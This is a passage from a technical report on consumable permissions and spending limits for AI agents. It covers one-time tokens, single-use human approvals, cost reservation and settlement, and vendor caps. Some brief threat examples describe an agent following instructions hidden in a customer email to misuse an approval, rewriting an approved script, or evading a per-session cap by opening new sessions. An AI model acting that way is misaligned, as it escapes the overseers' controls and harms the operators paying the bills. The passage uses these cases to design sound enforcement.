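The database already prevents double use, but tracking it in the logic too can keep a user's software from building proofs that will be rejected. Morgenstern and colleagues point to Nexus, an earlier system that counts uses at the enforcement point but doesn't distinguish one-time credentials in its logic. A user's software can then build a proof that appears correct but relies on the same credential twice, and the enforcement point rejects it.

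### Linear, affine and exactly once

Linear logic requires a proof to use each premise exactly once, while affine logic also lets a proof leave premises unused. From *A* and *B* together, affine logic can conclude *B* alone, but linear logic cannot, because *A* would be left over. Bugliesi and colleagues chose affine logic because it fits rights such as voting, which a person may exercise once or not at all. Bowers and colleagues chose linear logic so that a certificate could not silently disappear during a proof.

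For the person who holds the right, the two differ less than it seems. Linear logic requires a proof to use every consumable credential submitted with it, but Bob doesn't have to submit one. He can let Alice's permission lie unused for ever. The difference shows if his phone mistakenly adds a one-time permission for a vending machine to his proof for the door. A linear checker rejects that proof. An affine checker accepts it, and the system might then mark both permissions as spent. (Some programming languages apply the affine rule to values in a program, which a later section takes up.)

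Neither logic guarantees that the door will open. In linear logic, "exactly once" describes how a proof uses a premise, whereas engineers use the phrase to describe how often an action happens. At-most-once execution means that an action never happens twice but may not happen at all. Exactly-once execution means that it happens one time, even if something fails during the process. The file system marks a certificate before granting access, so it provides only at-most-once execution.

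Exactly-once execution is possible when the system can record the use and perform the action in a single transaction. For example, a shop can mark a voucher as used and credit the customer's account in one transaction if both records are in the same database. It can't do this for an email or a payment through another company, because these happen outside its database. Retrying such actions safely after a crash requires other methods, discussed later.

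### One-time tokens that hide the holder

Bob's ratifier receives a request with his name on it. Some services want to limit use without knowing who their users are, and for that they need to detect double use without an identity. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, do it with a nullifier, a random serial number that the issuer does not see until the client spends the token:

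1. The client picks a nullifier *k* and sends the issuer a commitment to it, which hides *k* but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. The issuer signs the commitment together with a number of credits.
3. To spend credits, the client reveals *k* and the amount, with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a signed token with this nullifier and enough credits.
4. The issuer refuses if *k* is on its list of used nullifiers. Otherwise it adds *k* to the list and issues a token for the remaining credits, with a new hidden nullifier.

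A client that spends the same token twice has to reveal the same *k* twice, so the issuer refuses the second attempt without learning who made it. The issuer also can't connect *k* to the purchase of the token, because it saw only the commitment at that point. If a client with 10 credits spends 4, the issuer learns that 4 were spent but not how many the client had.

Each token works once, but a chain of tokens acts as a counter, like the registrar's credentials for seats. In *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) propose that a client must wait for a replacement token before it can spend again. If a user gives copies of a token to ten friends, only the first copy to reach the service works. The drawback is that a client that spends 1 of 100 credits can't use the other 99 if the reply containing the replacement token never arrives. The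 service may keep the reply and send it again, but the draft also lets it delete the reply after a timeout, and the client then has to request a new credential.

An alternative design lets a client make several uses in parallel. Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specifies a credential, known as ARC, that a client can present a fixed number of times without letting the server link one use to another. In slides for a standards meeting in May, Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, gives the formula for the tag that accompanies each use:

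```
tag = (k + i)⁻¹ · H(context),   0 ≤ i < N
```

Here *k* is the client's secret, *i* is a number the client must not repeat, *N* is the limit, and *H* turns the context (for instance, one website on one day) into a point on an elliptic curve. With a limit of 5, a client has five values of *i* and so five different tags. A sixth use has to repeat a tag, which the server detects.

Patton points out that a quantum computer could recover *k + i* from a tag and so link a client's uses. Credit tokens avoid this problem because the commitment hides the nullifier however much computing power the attacker has. A quantum attacker could still forge credit tokens but could not use old records to find out who had spent tokens in the past.

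Because of this weakness, the Privacy Pass working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) stopped its standards work on ARC on 22 July 2026 to look for alternatives that stay unlinkable. The group had previously adopted the protocol, which is described in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The two credit-token documents are drafts from February 2026, not standards, and had an expiry date of 17 August 2026. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring these tokens as a way to limit the request rates of AI agents.

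The issuer of such tokens has to store every used nullifier for as long as its token could still be valid. Expiry dates let the issuer delete the nullifiers of expired tokens, which it would refuse anyway. In July 2026, the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026) invited final comments on an extension that lets Privacy Pass tokens carry an expiry date.

All these designs need a shared, up-to-date record, which a machine without a connection, such as a coffee machine in a shopping mall, cannot check. For such machines, Bussard and Molva's *One-Time Capabilities for Authorizations without Trust* proposes punishing double use instead of preventing it. Each visitor deposits an electronic cheque that the mall can cash only with a secret. The visitor's token hides copies of such secrets, each split into two pieces. At each use, the machine picks pairs at random and receives one piece from every pair, which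 reveals no secret. If the visitor uses the token again at a second machine, that machine almost certainly makes a different selection. When the mall later compares the two logs, it finds both pieces of some pair, recovers a secret and cashes the cheque.

In Bussard and Molva's example, each token has 50 pairs, and each machine picks 25 of them for one kind of piece. The chance that two machines pick the same 25 is about one in 126 trillion. But the mall can cash only one cheque, however many machines the visitor cheats, so the deposit has to exceed what a visitor could gain from many uses. A $50 deposit may protect ten free pages at a printer, but it would not help if the second use of a token deleted a company's database.

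### A human approval for one action

Many operators let an AI agent take risky actions only after a person approves them. Such an approval should be a consumable right, valid for one action. Suppose a customer-service agent asks at 14:00 to refund $40 to customer 4182, and a supervisor agrees. The ledger could store the approval like this:

```
tool:       refund
arguments:  customer = 4182, amount = 40.00 USD
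expires:    14:10
status:     unused
```

When the agent calls the refund tool, the enforcement point compares the tool and every argument with the approval and checks the time. It then changes the status from "unused" to "spent" in one step that no other request can interrupt, and forwards the call. As in the file system, the status changes only after the other checks pass, so a call that fails one of them does not use up the approval. The agent must not be able to create or edit approvals.

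If an approval doesn't specify the exact arguments, the supervisor has approved refunds in general. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a customer's email could then use the approval to send $4,000 to somebody else. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that manage servers, where permission to change how many copies of a program run also allows an agent to set the number to zero. The paper proposes checking the arguments of each call outside the agent, because an attacker may fully control the agent's choice of tools and arguments. It reports no measured results, but the reasoning applies directly to approvals.

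Even exact arguments may not be enough if one of them refers to something that can change. A supervisor might approve running *cleanup.sh*, and the agent could then rewrite the script before running it. The approval should include a digest of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents, and the system should run only the version that matches.

Without an expiry, an unused approval stays valid indefinitely. Suppose the agent gets its approval but the refund service is down, and a colleague pays the customer by hand that afternoon. If the agent returns to the case a week later, it can pay the customer again, because the tool and arguments still match the approval and nobody has used it. A ten-minute expiry leaves much less time for circumstances to change like this, though they still could.

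If nothing marks the approval as spent, the agent can repeat the approved action until the approval expires. An agent stuck in a loop that calls the tool every five seconds could make 120 refunds in ten minutes and pay out $4,800. Each call would be allowed because it has the right arguments and arrives in time.

If the supervisor wants to allow three identical refunds, the ledger can store a count of 3 instead of a status. If a payment needs approval from both finance and security, the ledger should mark both approvals as used in one transaction. Otherwise the agent could use up finance's approval before finding that security's has expired, and finance would have to approve the payment again.

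The refund service may also report an error after the ledger has marked the approval as used. The agent then has to ask for a new approval, even if no refund was paid. The supervisor should check the customer's account before agreeing, because the service may have paid the refund before it failed.

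## How can a limit hold when the cost is known only afterwards?

The supervisor in the last example approved a refund of exactly $40, so the ledger could mark the approval as spent before the money went out. The exact cost of a call to a language model is known only afterwards. Subtracting an upper bound before the call leaves money unused, while subtracting the actual cost afterwards can let spending exceed the limit. Reservation and settlement combine the two methods.

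### Reservation and settlement

Each use goes through five steps:

1. The enforcement point estimates the most that the use can cost, *r*.
2. The ledger refuses the use if the balance is below *r*. Otherwise it sets *r* aside.
3. The enforcement point forwards the request.
4. When the use ends, the ledger records the actual cost, *c*.
5. The ledger returns the difference, *r − c*, to the balance.

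Step 2 is a pre-update, and steps 4 and 5 are a post-update. Step 2 has to be an atomic check-and-debit, which means that the ledger tests the balance and reduces it in one step that no other request can interrupt. (A later section describes what happens when it isn't.)

Let *B* be the limit, *S* the total of all settled costs and *R* the total of all open reservations. Then the rule is:

```
test:      S + R + r ≤ B
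reserve:   R becomes R + r
settle:    R becomes R − r,  and S becomes S + c
```

The test keeps *S + R* at or below *B* whenever the ledger adds a reservation. Settlement changes *S + R* by *c − r*, which is zero or negative if the call cost no more than its reservation. So *S + R* can never rise above *B*. Calls that are still running have cost at most *R* so far, which means that actual spending stays within the limit even while calls are in progress. For all calls *i* together:

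```
if    c_i ≤ r_i for every call,  and  S + R ≤ B at all times
then  total cost = Σ c_i ≤ B
```

The argument works for any number of calls, including overlapping ones. The earlier bounds for a post-update held only for a user who waits for each call to finish. If some calls cost more than their reservations, the total can exceed *B* by at most the sum of those excesses.

Suppose an agent has a $10 limit, has spent $7, and has reserved $2 for a call that is still running. That leaves a balance of $1, so the ledger refuses a second call that needs a $2 reservation. The first call then ends and costs only 50 cents, which raises the balance to $2.50, and the same request would now succeed. Because a refusal can be temporary, an enforcement point that holds the request until the open calls settle will lose less work than one that rejects it.

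### Prepaid telephony

Phone companies that sell prepaid service have this problem with every call and download, and their industry has a mature standard for it. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), also known as RFC 8506, is the current version. Diameter is a protocol that network equipment uses to check who a customer is and what the customer may do. The credit-control application adds a client in the equipment that provides the service and a server that manages the customer's account. In this report's terms, the client is the enforcement point and the server keeps the ledger.

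The server reserves money but usually grants units that the client can measure, such as seconds or megabytes. For example, a customer with $5 might download data at 10 cents a megabyte from a server that grants 20 megabytes at a time.

Before the customer receives any data, the client sends the server a first request for credit. The server works out the price, reserves $2 and grants 20 megabytes.

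**Renewal.** The client measures how much data the customer uses. When the customer has used the 20 megabytes, the client reports this and requests more. The server deducts $2 from the account and reserves another $2. The server can also put a time limit on a grant. The client must then report when the time runs out, even if units are left.

At the second renewal, the account has only $1 left, enough for 10 more megabytes. The server reserves the $1, grants the 10 megabytes and marks them as the last units.

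The customer stops after 4 of the 10 megabytes. The client sends a final report of the 4 megabytes used, and the server deducts 40 cents and returns 60 cents.

| Message | Use reported | Deducted so far | Reserved | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | none | $0 | $2 | $3 |
| First renewal | 20 MB | $2 | $2 | $1 |
| Second renewal | 20 MB | $4 | $1 | $0 |
| Final report | 4 MB | $4.40 | $0 | $0.60 |

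These renewals resemble the ongoing updates described earlier, except that the server reserves the money for each portion before the customer uses it, so the point at which the client has to stop is set in advance. The grant size is a compromise. With 1-megabyte grants, the server would never hold more than 10 cents, but the client would have to contact it more than 40 times during this download.

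The signal for the last units means that the client should not expect another grant. When the units run out, the client can end the service, redirect the customer to a page for adding money, or restrict the customer to certain destinations. Bertz and colleagues require every client to support at least the first option. An agent given a similar warning could use its last call to write up what it has found.

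Prices can change during a grant. If the price will rise from 10 to 20 cents per megabyte at six o'clock, the server should calculate the grant as if the customer will use all of it after six. A $2 reservation then covers 10 megabytes instead of 20. If the customer uses them all before six, they cost $1 and the other $1 goes back to the balance.

Several services may also draw on one account at the same time. Suppose one costs $1 a megabyte and another 50 cents, and the server reserves $3 of the customer's $5 for the first and $2 for the second. After 3 megabytes of the first service its reservation is gone, although the customer may have no use for the $2 set aside for the other. To avoid splitting credit into many small reservations, the server can put the grants into a pool. Each service has a multiplier that reflects its price, here 10 and 5, and the client must ask for more credit when

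```
10 × C1 + 5 × C2 ≥ 50
```

where *C1* and *C2* are the megabytes used. The customer can now have 3 megabytes of the first service and 4 of the second, or 5 of the first and none of the second.

The standard also has simpler requests for cases that don't need a reservation. A client can have the server deduct a price immediately, which suits services that are practically certain to succeed. It can also check whether the balance covers a price without setting anything aside. Bertz and colleagues point out that a positive answer doesn't guarantee that the money will still be there when the client requests it.

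Card payments use the same two stages under the names authorization and capture. When a guest checks into a hotel, the hotel may ask the card's issuer to authorize $500. The authorization reduces the guest's available credit by that amount. At check-out the hotel captures the final bill of $430, and the issuer releases the other $70. An authorization expires if the merchant doesn't capture the money in time. Some trades break the condition that the cost must not exceed the reservation. A restaurant may authorize the bill and then capture a larger amount that includes the tip.

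### What to reserve for a model call

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the caller sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. The caller can set a ceiling on the output, at which the model has to stop even in the middle of a sentence. This gives an upper bound:

```
r = (most input tokens × input price) + (output ceiling × output price)
```

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose an agent has $10 and sends this model a request with an output ceiling of 5,000 tokens. The enforcement point estimates the input at no more than 25,000 tokens. The input turns out to be 20,000 tokens, and the model answers in 1,000.

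| | Reservation | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 25,000 tokens: $0.10 | 20,000 tokens: $0.08 |
| Output | 5,000 tokens: $0.10 | 1,000 tokens: $0.02 |
| Total | $0.20 | $0.10 |

The balance drops to $9.80 during the call and rises to $9.90 at settlement. The same call to Claude Fable 5.2 would need a 40-cent reservation, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices exactly twice as high.

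Unless the caller caps the answer's length, the reservation has to cover the longest answer the model can give. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens at $50 per million, which comes to $6.40 for the output alone. An agent with $10 could then run only one call at a time, even if its typical answer is 2,000 tokens and costs 10 cents. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the output part of the reservation falls to 20 cents.

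The caller can measure its text before sending it, but the provider may bill for more input than that. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic adds 286 tokens of instructions to any request that includes tools, and its set of browser tools adds about 6,600. If the model searches the web during the call, each search costs 1 cent and the results count as further input. A research paper that the model fetches can add 125,000 tokens, which cost 50 cents at Opus 5.5's price, more than the reservation in the example. An operator who relies on reservations therefore needs to set the fetch tool's own limit on content.

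The price per token can vary too. Anthropic can cache part of a prompt so that later calls can reuse it cheaply. For Opus 5.5, a million input tokens cost $8 to write to the one-hour cache and 20 cents to read back. The 25,000 tokens in the example could therefore cost anything from half a cent to 20 cents, so a safe reservation uses the highest price that could apply.

A small error in the estimated token count can cause a large error in the estimated cost near a price threshold. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 272,000 tokens and $20 per million for longer ones. An estimate of 270,000 tokens gives an input cost of $2.70. If the true number is 275,000, the input costs $5.50, which is about twice the estimate even though the token count was off by less than 2 per cent.

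### How far estimates exceed actual costs

*Token Budgets* (Khan, June 2026) measures how much money such reservations set aside in practice. The library it tests is Khan's own, written for the programming language Rust. The library reserves an upper bound before each call and returns the unused part afterwards. It also makes the compiler reject programs that copy a budget or spend it twice, which matters when several agents share one. The dollar limit itself depends on ordinary subtraction while the program runs.

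The library's default estimate counts the bytes in the whole request, including earlier messages and tool descriptions, and treats every byte as a token. This is deliberately too high, since a token of English text is about four characters long. For Anthropic's models, the default doubles the count to allow for tokens the provider adds. Without this doubling, the largest undercount Khan observed was a factor of 1.88, for nested tool descriptions, so the doubling covers it only narrowly.

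For the Opus 5.5 call above, this method would count about 80,000 bytes, double that number to get 160,000 tokens, and reserve 64 cents for an input that costs 8 cents.

| Estimate | Reservation relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte count with a margin | 6.20 times on average, median 2.51 | negligible |
| Adaptive byte count | median 2.11 times | negligible |
| Direct token count | about 1.0 to 1.1 times | 939 to 1,749 milliseconds on average |

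The figures for the default come from 5,190 calls. The average is far above the median because a minority of calls reserved many times what they cost. In a direct comparison, calls used 47.5 per cent of the reserved money with the adaptive estimate and 25.5 per cent with the default, so the reservations were about 2.1 and 3.9 times the cost. This is a larger improvement than the two medians suggest. The adaptive estimate was never too low on 100 test prompts, though its failure rate could still be up to about 3 per cent.

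Direct counting gets the number of tokens from a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before each call. This delays the call, so an agent that makes 50 calls one after another would wait an extra 47 to 87 seconds. In advice to operators, Khan gives a wider range of about 0.7 to 3.9 seconds a call. Counting also improves only the input part of the estimate. In the Opus 5.5 example, an exact count of 20,000 tokens would lower the reservation from 20 to 18 cents, which is still 1.8 times the actual cost, because the ceiling allows five times as much output as the model wrote. The reservation can be close to the actual cost only if input makes up most of the cost or the answer nearly reaches its ceiling.

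A larger margin ties up more money whether or not it is needed. On one task, Khan varied the margin from 1.0 to 3.0, and the share of reserved money that calls actually used fell from 60.1 to 30.4 per cent. None of the 75 runs exceeded its limit, even at the smallest margin, so the larger margins brought no benefit there. Their purpose is to protect against unusual requests. In a separate test, a Python version with a cruder estimate reserved too little for requests with tool descriptions, and spending on an Anthropic model reached 168 per cent of the limit.

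### The assumptions behind the bound

Khan proves the same bound as above for an idealised version of the library, given five assumptions:

| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| The estimate is at least the number of input tokens on the bill | The provider adds text or changes its tokenizer |
| The bill contains no more output tokens than the ceiling allows | The provider charges for hidden reasoning outside the ceiling |
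| Prices stay the same during the session | The provider raises a price |
| The cost reported at settlement is at least the amount on the bill | The usage report is missing or incomplete, for instance after a cancelled answer |
| Every budget is below 2⁶³ units of a thousandth of a cent | Somebody sets a limit above $92 trillion |

The first three together ensure that no call costs more than its reservation. An outdated price list does no harm if its prices are too high. A client that still uses Claude Fable 5.1's prices of $10 and $50 for Fable 5.2, which costs $8 and $40, reserves a quarter too much. Using Fable 5.2's prices for Fable 5.1 would reserve a fifth too little and could break the limit.

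The fourth assumption matters only for refunds. A system that never returned money could ignore usage reports altogether, but each call would then use up its full reservation. At 20 cents a call, the agent with $10 would get 50 calls instead of 99. Khan follows this stricter rule for calls that fail: the library keeps the whole reservation. That may charge the agent for work the provider never did, but it prevents the unlimited retries that a plain post-update allows. With 20-cent reservations, $10 runs out after 50 failures. (A server under RFC 8506 does the opposite and returns the reserved units to the customer when it detects a failure during a session.)

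Khan excludes reasoning models from the bound because of the second assumption. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for those tokens even when the caller can't see them. According to the paper, the hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the output ceiling doesn't limit it. If that were true of the Opus 5.5 call above, an answer of 1,000 visible tokens could come with 5,000 to 50,000 hidden ones, and the call would cost between 20 cents and $1.10, against a reservation of 20 cents. The exclusion is unnecessary if the provider's ceiling counts hidden and visible tokens together, because the second assumption then holds and the ordinary reservation is enough. Operators should check this for each model before they rely on the bound.

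Where the ceiling doesn't cover hidden tokens, Khan recommends limiting them with the provider's own controls and adding them to the reservation. This is simple with a numerical limit. For example, 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million add about 1.5 cents. OpenAI's effort setting is less useful because it offers levels from "low" to "max" instead of a number of tokens. The operator has to estimate how many tokens each level produces, and Khan reports that first estimates of this kind have been wrong by a factor of ten. Reservations for calls with extended reasoning came to 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

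### The price of caution

A reservation that is too high ties up money while the call runs. Khan gives the example of an operator with 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents, who would reserve $3,000 a day to spend $500. That $3,000 is a daily total, and most of it returns to the balance as calls settle. If each reservation stays open for 30 seconds and the calls are spread evenly over the day, only about $1 is set aside at any moment. Reserving too much is therefore a small problem for a large account, but it becomes serious when one reservation takes up much of the limit or when many calls run at once.

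One of Khan's tests shows the effect on a small budget. An agent had 40 tasks and a limit of 5 cents, and the library was connected to Rig, a Rust framework for building agents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the library refused the other 18. The completed tasks cost 0.18 cents each on average, so all 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, and the limit made about 13 of the refusals necessary. The remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for the other five or so, but the library refused them because it reserved an average of 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents per task, which was slightly more than the balance.

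If the limit is smaller than a single reservation, spending stays within it only because the agent can't make any calls, even ones that would cost well under the limit.

Some programs are hard to fit into this scheme, however large the budget. For example, an agent may start sub-agents that start more sub-agents, depending on what they find. According to Khan, the developer must either reserve enough budget at the start for the worst case of the whole tree of agents or rewrite the program as a loop that reserves budget for one step at a time.

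Lowering the output ceiling reduces the reservation without weakening the guarantee, but it can cut off an answer that the agent has already paid for. The agent could ask the model to continue in a new call, much as a phone client renews its grant, but unlike the phone client it would have to resend the earlier text. For the Opus 5.5 request, resending the 20,000 input tokens would cost another 8 cents at the normal price, or 0.4 cents if the provider can read them from its cache.

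## Which of these rules do agent spending limits, API budgets and action quotas follow?

Most spending limits that AI and cloud providers offer follow the post-update rule. The provider records the cost of each request after it runs and refuses new requests once the total reaches the limit. Reservations are rarer because they need a cost estimate before every call. Payments by agents are the main exception, since the seller usually states the price before the agent pays.

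### Monthly limits

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls that can each cover a whole organisation or a single project. A spend alert is a soft limit that sends a notification but lets traffic continue. Once spending reaches a hard spend limit, further requests fail until the next monthly cycle begins or somebody raises or removes the limit. Recorded spending can slightly exceed a hard limit because the platform may process a few more requests before the refusal takes effect everywhere.

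OpenAI has changed what a project limit does at least twice. In May 2024, requests above the monthly limit would be rejected, according to the settings page quoted in Willison's *OpenAI* (2024). A customer later reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Project limits not being respected*, that support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications. Today customers can choose whether a limit blocks requests or only sends notifications. An operator who set a limit in 2024 could have lost its protection without changing any settings.

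Anthropic caps how much most customers can spend each calendar month. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the cap is $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the organisation's tier. Once an organisation reaches its cap, the service refuses its requests until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless it moves to a higher tier. Customers can set lower limits for the whole organisation or for a workspace, which is a subdivision of it.

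When a customer reaches the tier cap, Anthropic's service returns error 429, the same code it uses for a temporary rate limit, but without the usual note on how long to wait. An agent whose software automatically retries every request that returns a 429 could keep failing for weeks. The software should check the more detailed error code and stop retrying if the cap has been reached.

Google's limits are narrower. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced spend caps as a public preview on 28 July 2026. Each cap covers one service in one project for a month. When it takes effect, that service is blocked until a person lifts the block, while other services keep running. The system compares the cap with estimated costs before discounts, because actual costs can take more than a day to appear (Google Cloud, *Manage spend cap budgets*).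 A separate monthly cap for Gemini API projects takes effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for use during the delay (Google, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

An AWS feature limits a project's monthly costs before tax, across all services. When costs reach the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops everything in it. AWS announced the feature on 16 September 2026 and has released it to a limited number of customers. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a simpler monthly cap for each workspace. The service rejects requests once a workspace exceeds its cap.

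### Limits on one run or one person

A monthly limit can be far too large for a single task. If a team has $1,000 a month, one agent that gets stuck on the first day could spend all of it. Some vendors therefore also limit each run.

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a spending cap that Anthropic offers for sessions, which are agent runs it hosts. The service adds up the cost of all tokens used in the session, including by sub-agents, at public list prices. Between model requests, it compares the total with the cap. When the total reaches the cap, the service pauses the session and keeps the agent's files and conversation.

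In the demonstration, Avilla set a 10-cent cap for an agent researching a software market. The session paused after 11 tool calls, having cost 12 cents, an overshoot that is usual with a post-update. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. The cap covers only token costs, so separate fees, such as a charge per web search, need their own limits.

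How this limit fits into Park and Sandhu's scheme depends on what counts as one use. If each model request is a use, the system decides whether to allow it beforehand and updates the total afterward. If the whole session is one use, the same checks are ongoing, and the system stops the session partway through when it reaches the limit.

*Budget* describes a similar limit in Docker's software for running agents. A run has no cap by default, but an operator can cap its spending, token use or working time. If the run crosses a cap, it stops with a message identifying the limit it crossed.

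Limits can also apply to individual people. Anthropic documents a gateway that a company can place between its developers' coding agents and the model provider. Before each request, the gateway looks up how much the developer has spent in the current day, week or month, and refuses the request if the developer is over a cap. After each response, a meter adds the cost to the developer's total. This is the same rule as the metered library's, described earlier, plus a check that the library's rule lacked.

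If a developer's software aborts a response midway, the gateway also charges for the text already sent, estimating its length at about four characters per token. A plain post-update would charge nothing for these requests, so a developer could avoid the cap by cancelling every answer just before it ended.

In this gateway, an organisation's cap is the default limit for each member, not a shared pool. With a cap of $500 a month, 40 developers can spend a total of $20,000 a month. Likewise, each song list in the earlier example had its own limit of ten burns.

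Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a limit that works only by informing the model. The developer states how many tokens the agent may use in one turn, meaning everything it does in response to one user message. The model sees a countdown as it works but can continue past zero, so the budget is a soft limit. The only hard limit is the output ceiling on each request.

### Quotas that refill

A monthly budget uses a fixed window, so the total returns to zero at set times, no matter how much was spent just before. Anthropic's developer gateway, for example, resets daily caps at midnight UTC, weekly caps on Monday and monthly caps on the first of the month.

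Suppose a contractor has a spending cap of $100 a day, which resets at midnight. The contractor's agent could spend $100 between 23:30 and midnight and another $100 by 00:30. It would then have spent $200 in an hour, twice the daily limit, without breaking the rule on either day. This can happen at any reset.

A sliding window prevents this by adding up, at each request, the use in the previous 24 hours. At 00:10 the first $100 still counts, so the system refuses the request. The agent can't spend more until 23:30, when the oldest charges start to drop out of the window. The drawback is that the system has to store the time and amount of every charge in the window, whereas a fixed window needs only a single total. The temporal policies described earlier use sliding windows, which AWS limits to 24 hours.

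A token bucket needs less storage. The name is older than language models, and its "tokens" are simply units of permission. The bucket holds at most *C* units and refills at a steady rate *r*. When a request for *n* units arrives, the system does this:

```
refill:  level = min(C, level + r × time since the last update)
test:    level ≥ n
debit:   level = level − n
```

The system stores only the level and the time of the last update. It doesn't need to add units continuously, because it can work out the refill when the next request comes. In any period of length *T*, an agent can use at most the units in a full bucket plus those that arrive during the period:

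```
use in a period of length T  ≤  C + r × T
```

A large bucket, like a fixed window, can let an agent exceed its quota. For a quota of 60 requests a minute, the bucket might hold 60 units and gain one a second. An agent that has been idle can then send 120 requests in a minute, 60 at once and another 60 as the bucket refills. A bucket that holds one unit allows at most 61, but it also blocks the second of two simultaneous requests, even if the agent has sent nothing else all day.

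| Rule for 60 requests a minute | Most requests in any minute | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | A count and the start of the window |
| Sliding window | 60 | The times of up to 60 requests |
| Token bucket with 60 units | 120 | A level and a time |
| Token bucket with 1 unit | 61 | A level and a time |

Anthropic uses token buckets for its rate limits and warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. It has separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. The service estimates input tokens at the start of a request and corrects the figure during the request, much like a reservation with settlement. It updates the output count continuously as the model writes. A high output ceiling therefore uses none of this quota in advance, although a budget based on reservations would set aside money for it.

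Anthropic also limits how fast an organisation's use can grow. Each minute, it may use up to its recent peak plus a fixed step, within its ordinary limit. If the recent peak is 100,000 tokens a minute and the step is 50,000, the organisation can use 150,000 in the next minute and, if it uses all of that, 200,000 in the one after. Successful use raises what the organisation may do next, as it did for the nurse who observed operations. Unlike the nurse's permission, the extra allowance disappears after a quiet period.

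Operators can set their own quotas on their agents' use of tools. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes limits on requests, tokens or simultaneous connections for each caller, service or tool. A request must be within every limit that applies to it. The connection limit follows the rule for places that users occupy and give back.

### Payments by agents

An operator can limit each purchase, the total of all purchases, or both. A limit on each purchase, like the earlier rule on single transfers, needs no stored number but does not limit the total. An agent that may spend up to $200 at a time without approval can place 50 orders of $199 and spend $9,950. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes this failure, in which every order is below the approval threshold and nothing compares their sum with the budget.

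A total limit alone doesn't restrict the size of each purchase. An agent with $100 for a research task could spend $95 on the first article it finds. Adding a limit of, say, $5 per purchase makes it unlikely that one bad decision uses up the budget, while the total still limits what the operator can lose on the whole task.

AWS's payment service for agents, which became generally available on 18 August 2026, limits the total an agent can spend in a session. AWS's *Create a payment session* shows how a developer sets a maximum amount and an expiry time, such as $100 and 60 minutes. AWS records the amounts spent and remaining, and refuses further payments once the session expires or the maximum has been spent.

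Many of these payments use x402, a protocol in which a web server answers a request with "payment required" and a price. The agent's side pays and sends back proof. According to AWS's *Process a payment*, the service takes these steps:

1. It validates the payment request.
2. It checks the session's budget.
3. It signs the transaction with the customer's digital wallet.
4. It returns the proof, which the agent passes to the seller.

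AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, written for the preview version, adds that the service deducts the amount before signing, and that a payment does not count against the budget if the signing fails. The rule is therefore a pre-update with a refund when signing fails, but not when a seller takes the payment and delivers nothing.

A fixed price doesn't suit services such as model calls, whose cost depends on use. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) therefore announces support for an x402 option called "upto", in which the agent agrees to a ceiling instead of a price (The Paypers, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*). A safe budget has to reserve the whole ceiling, as it would for a model call, and settle the actual cost afterwards.

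### The limits side by side

| Limit | What it counts | Scope | Who updates the total, and when | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | US dollars a month | Organisation or project | OpenAI, as it records costs | Notification only |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | US dollars a month | Organisation or project | OpenAI, as it records costs | Refusal of further requests |
| Anthropic monthly limits | US dollars a calendar month | Organisation or workspace | Anthropic, as it records costs | Refusal of further requests |
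| Anthropic session budget | US dollars at list prices | Session, with its sub-agents | Anthropic, between model requests | Pause |
| Anthropic task budget | Tokens | One turn of an agent | Anthropic, while the model works | None: the model only sees a countdown |
| Anthropic developer gateway | Estimated US dollars a day, week or month | Developer | The company's gateway, after each response | Refusal of further requests |
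| Google Cloud spend cap | Estimated cost a month | One service in one project | Google, within minutes | Block until a person lifts it |
| AWS spend limit | US dollars a month before tax | Project | AWS, as it records costs | Pause of the whole project |
| AWS payment session | US dollars | Payment session | AWS, before it signs a payment | Refusal of the payment |
| AWS temporal policy | Events or amounts in up to 24 hours | Policy session | AWS, as it records each event | Refusal of the action |
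| AWS gateway rate limit | Requests, tokens or connections | Caller, service or tool | The gateway, as traffic passes | Refusal of the request |
| Docker run budget | US dollars, tokens or working time | Run | Docker's software, during the run | Stop |

For most of these limits, the provider keeps the running total where the agent can't change it, but the agent may still be able to start a new count. In AWS's temporal policies, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. AWS warns that "at most *N* calls per session" therefore does not limit a caller's activity across sessions. If the agent's own code chooses the identifier, an agent that reaches its limit could continue under a new identifier.

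Docker keeps its counters in the running program's memory, so restarting the server gives a resumed conversation a fresh budget. With either product, the operator needs a second, wider limit, such as a monthly one for the whole project, and should allow only trusted code to open a session.

### Why a limit on steps does not limit money

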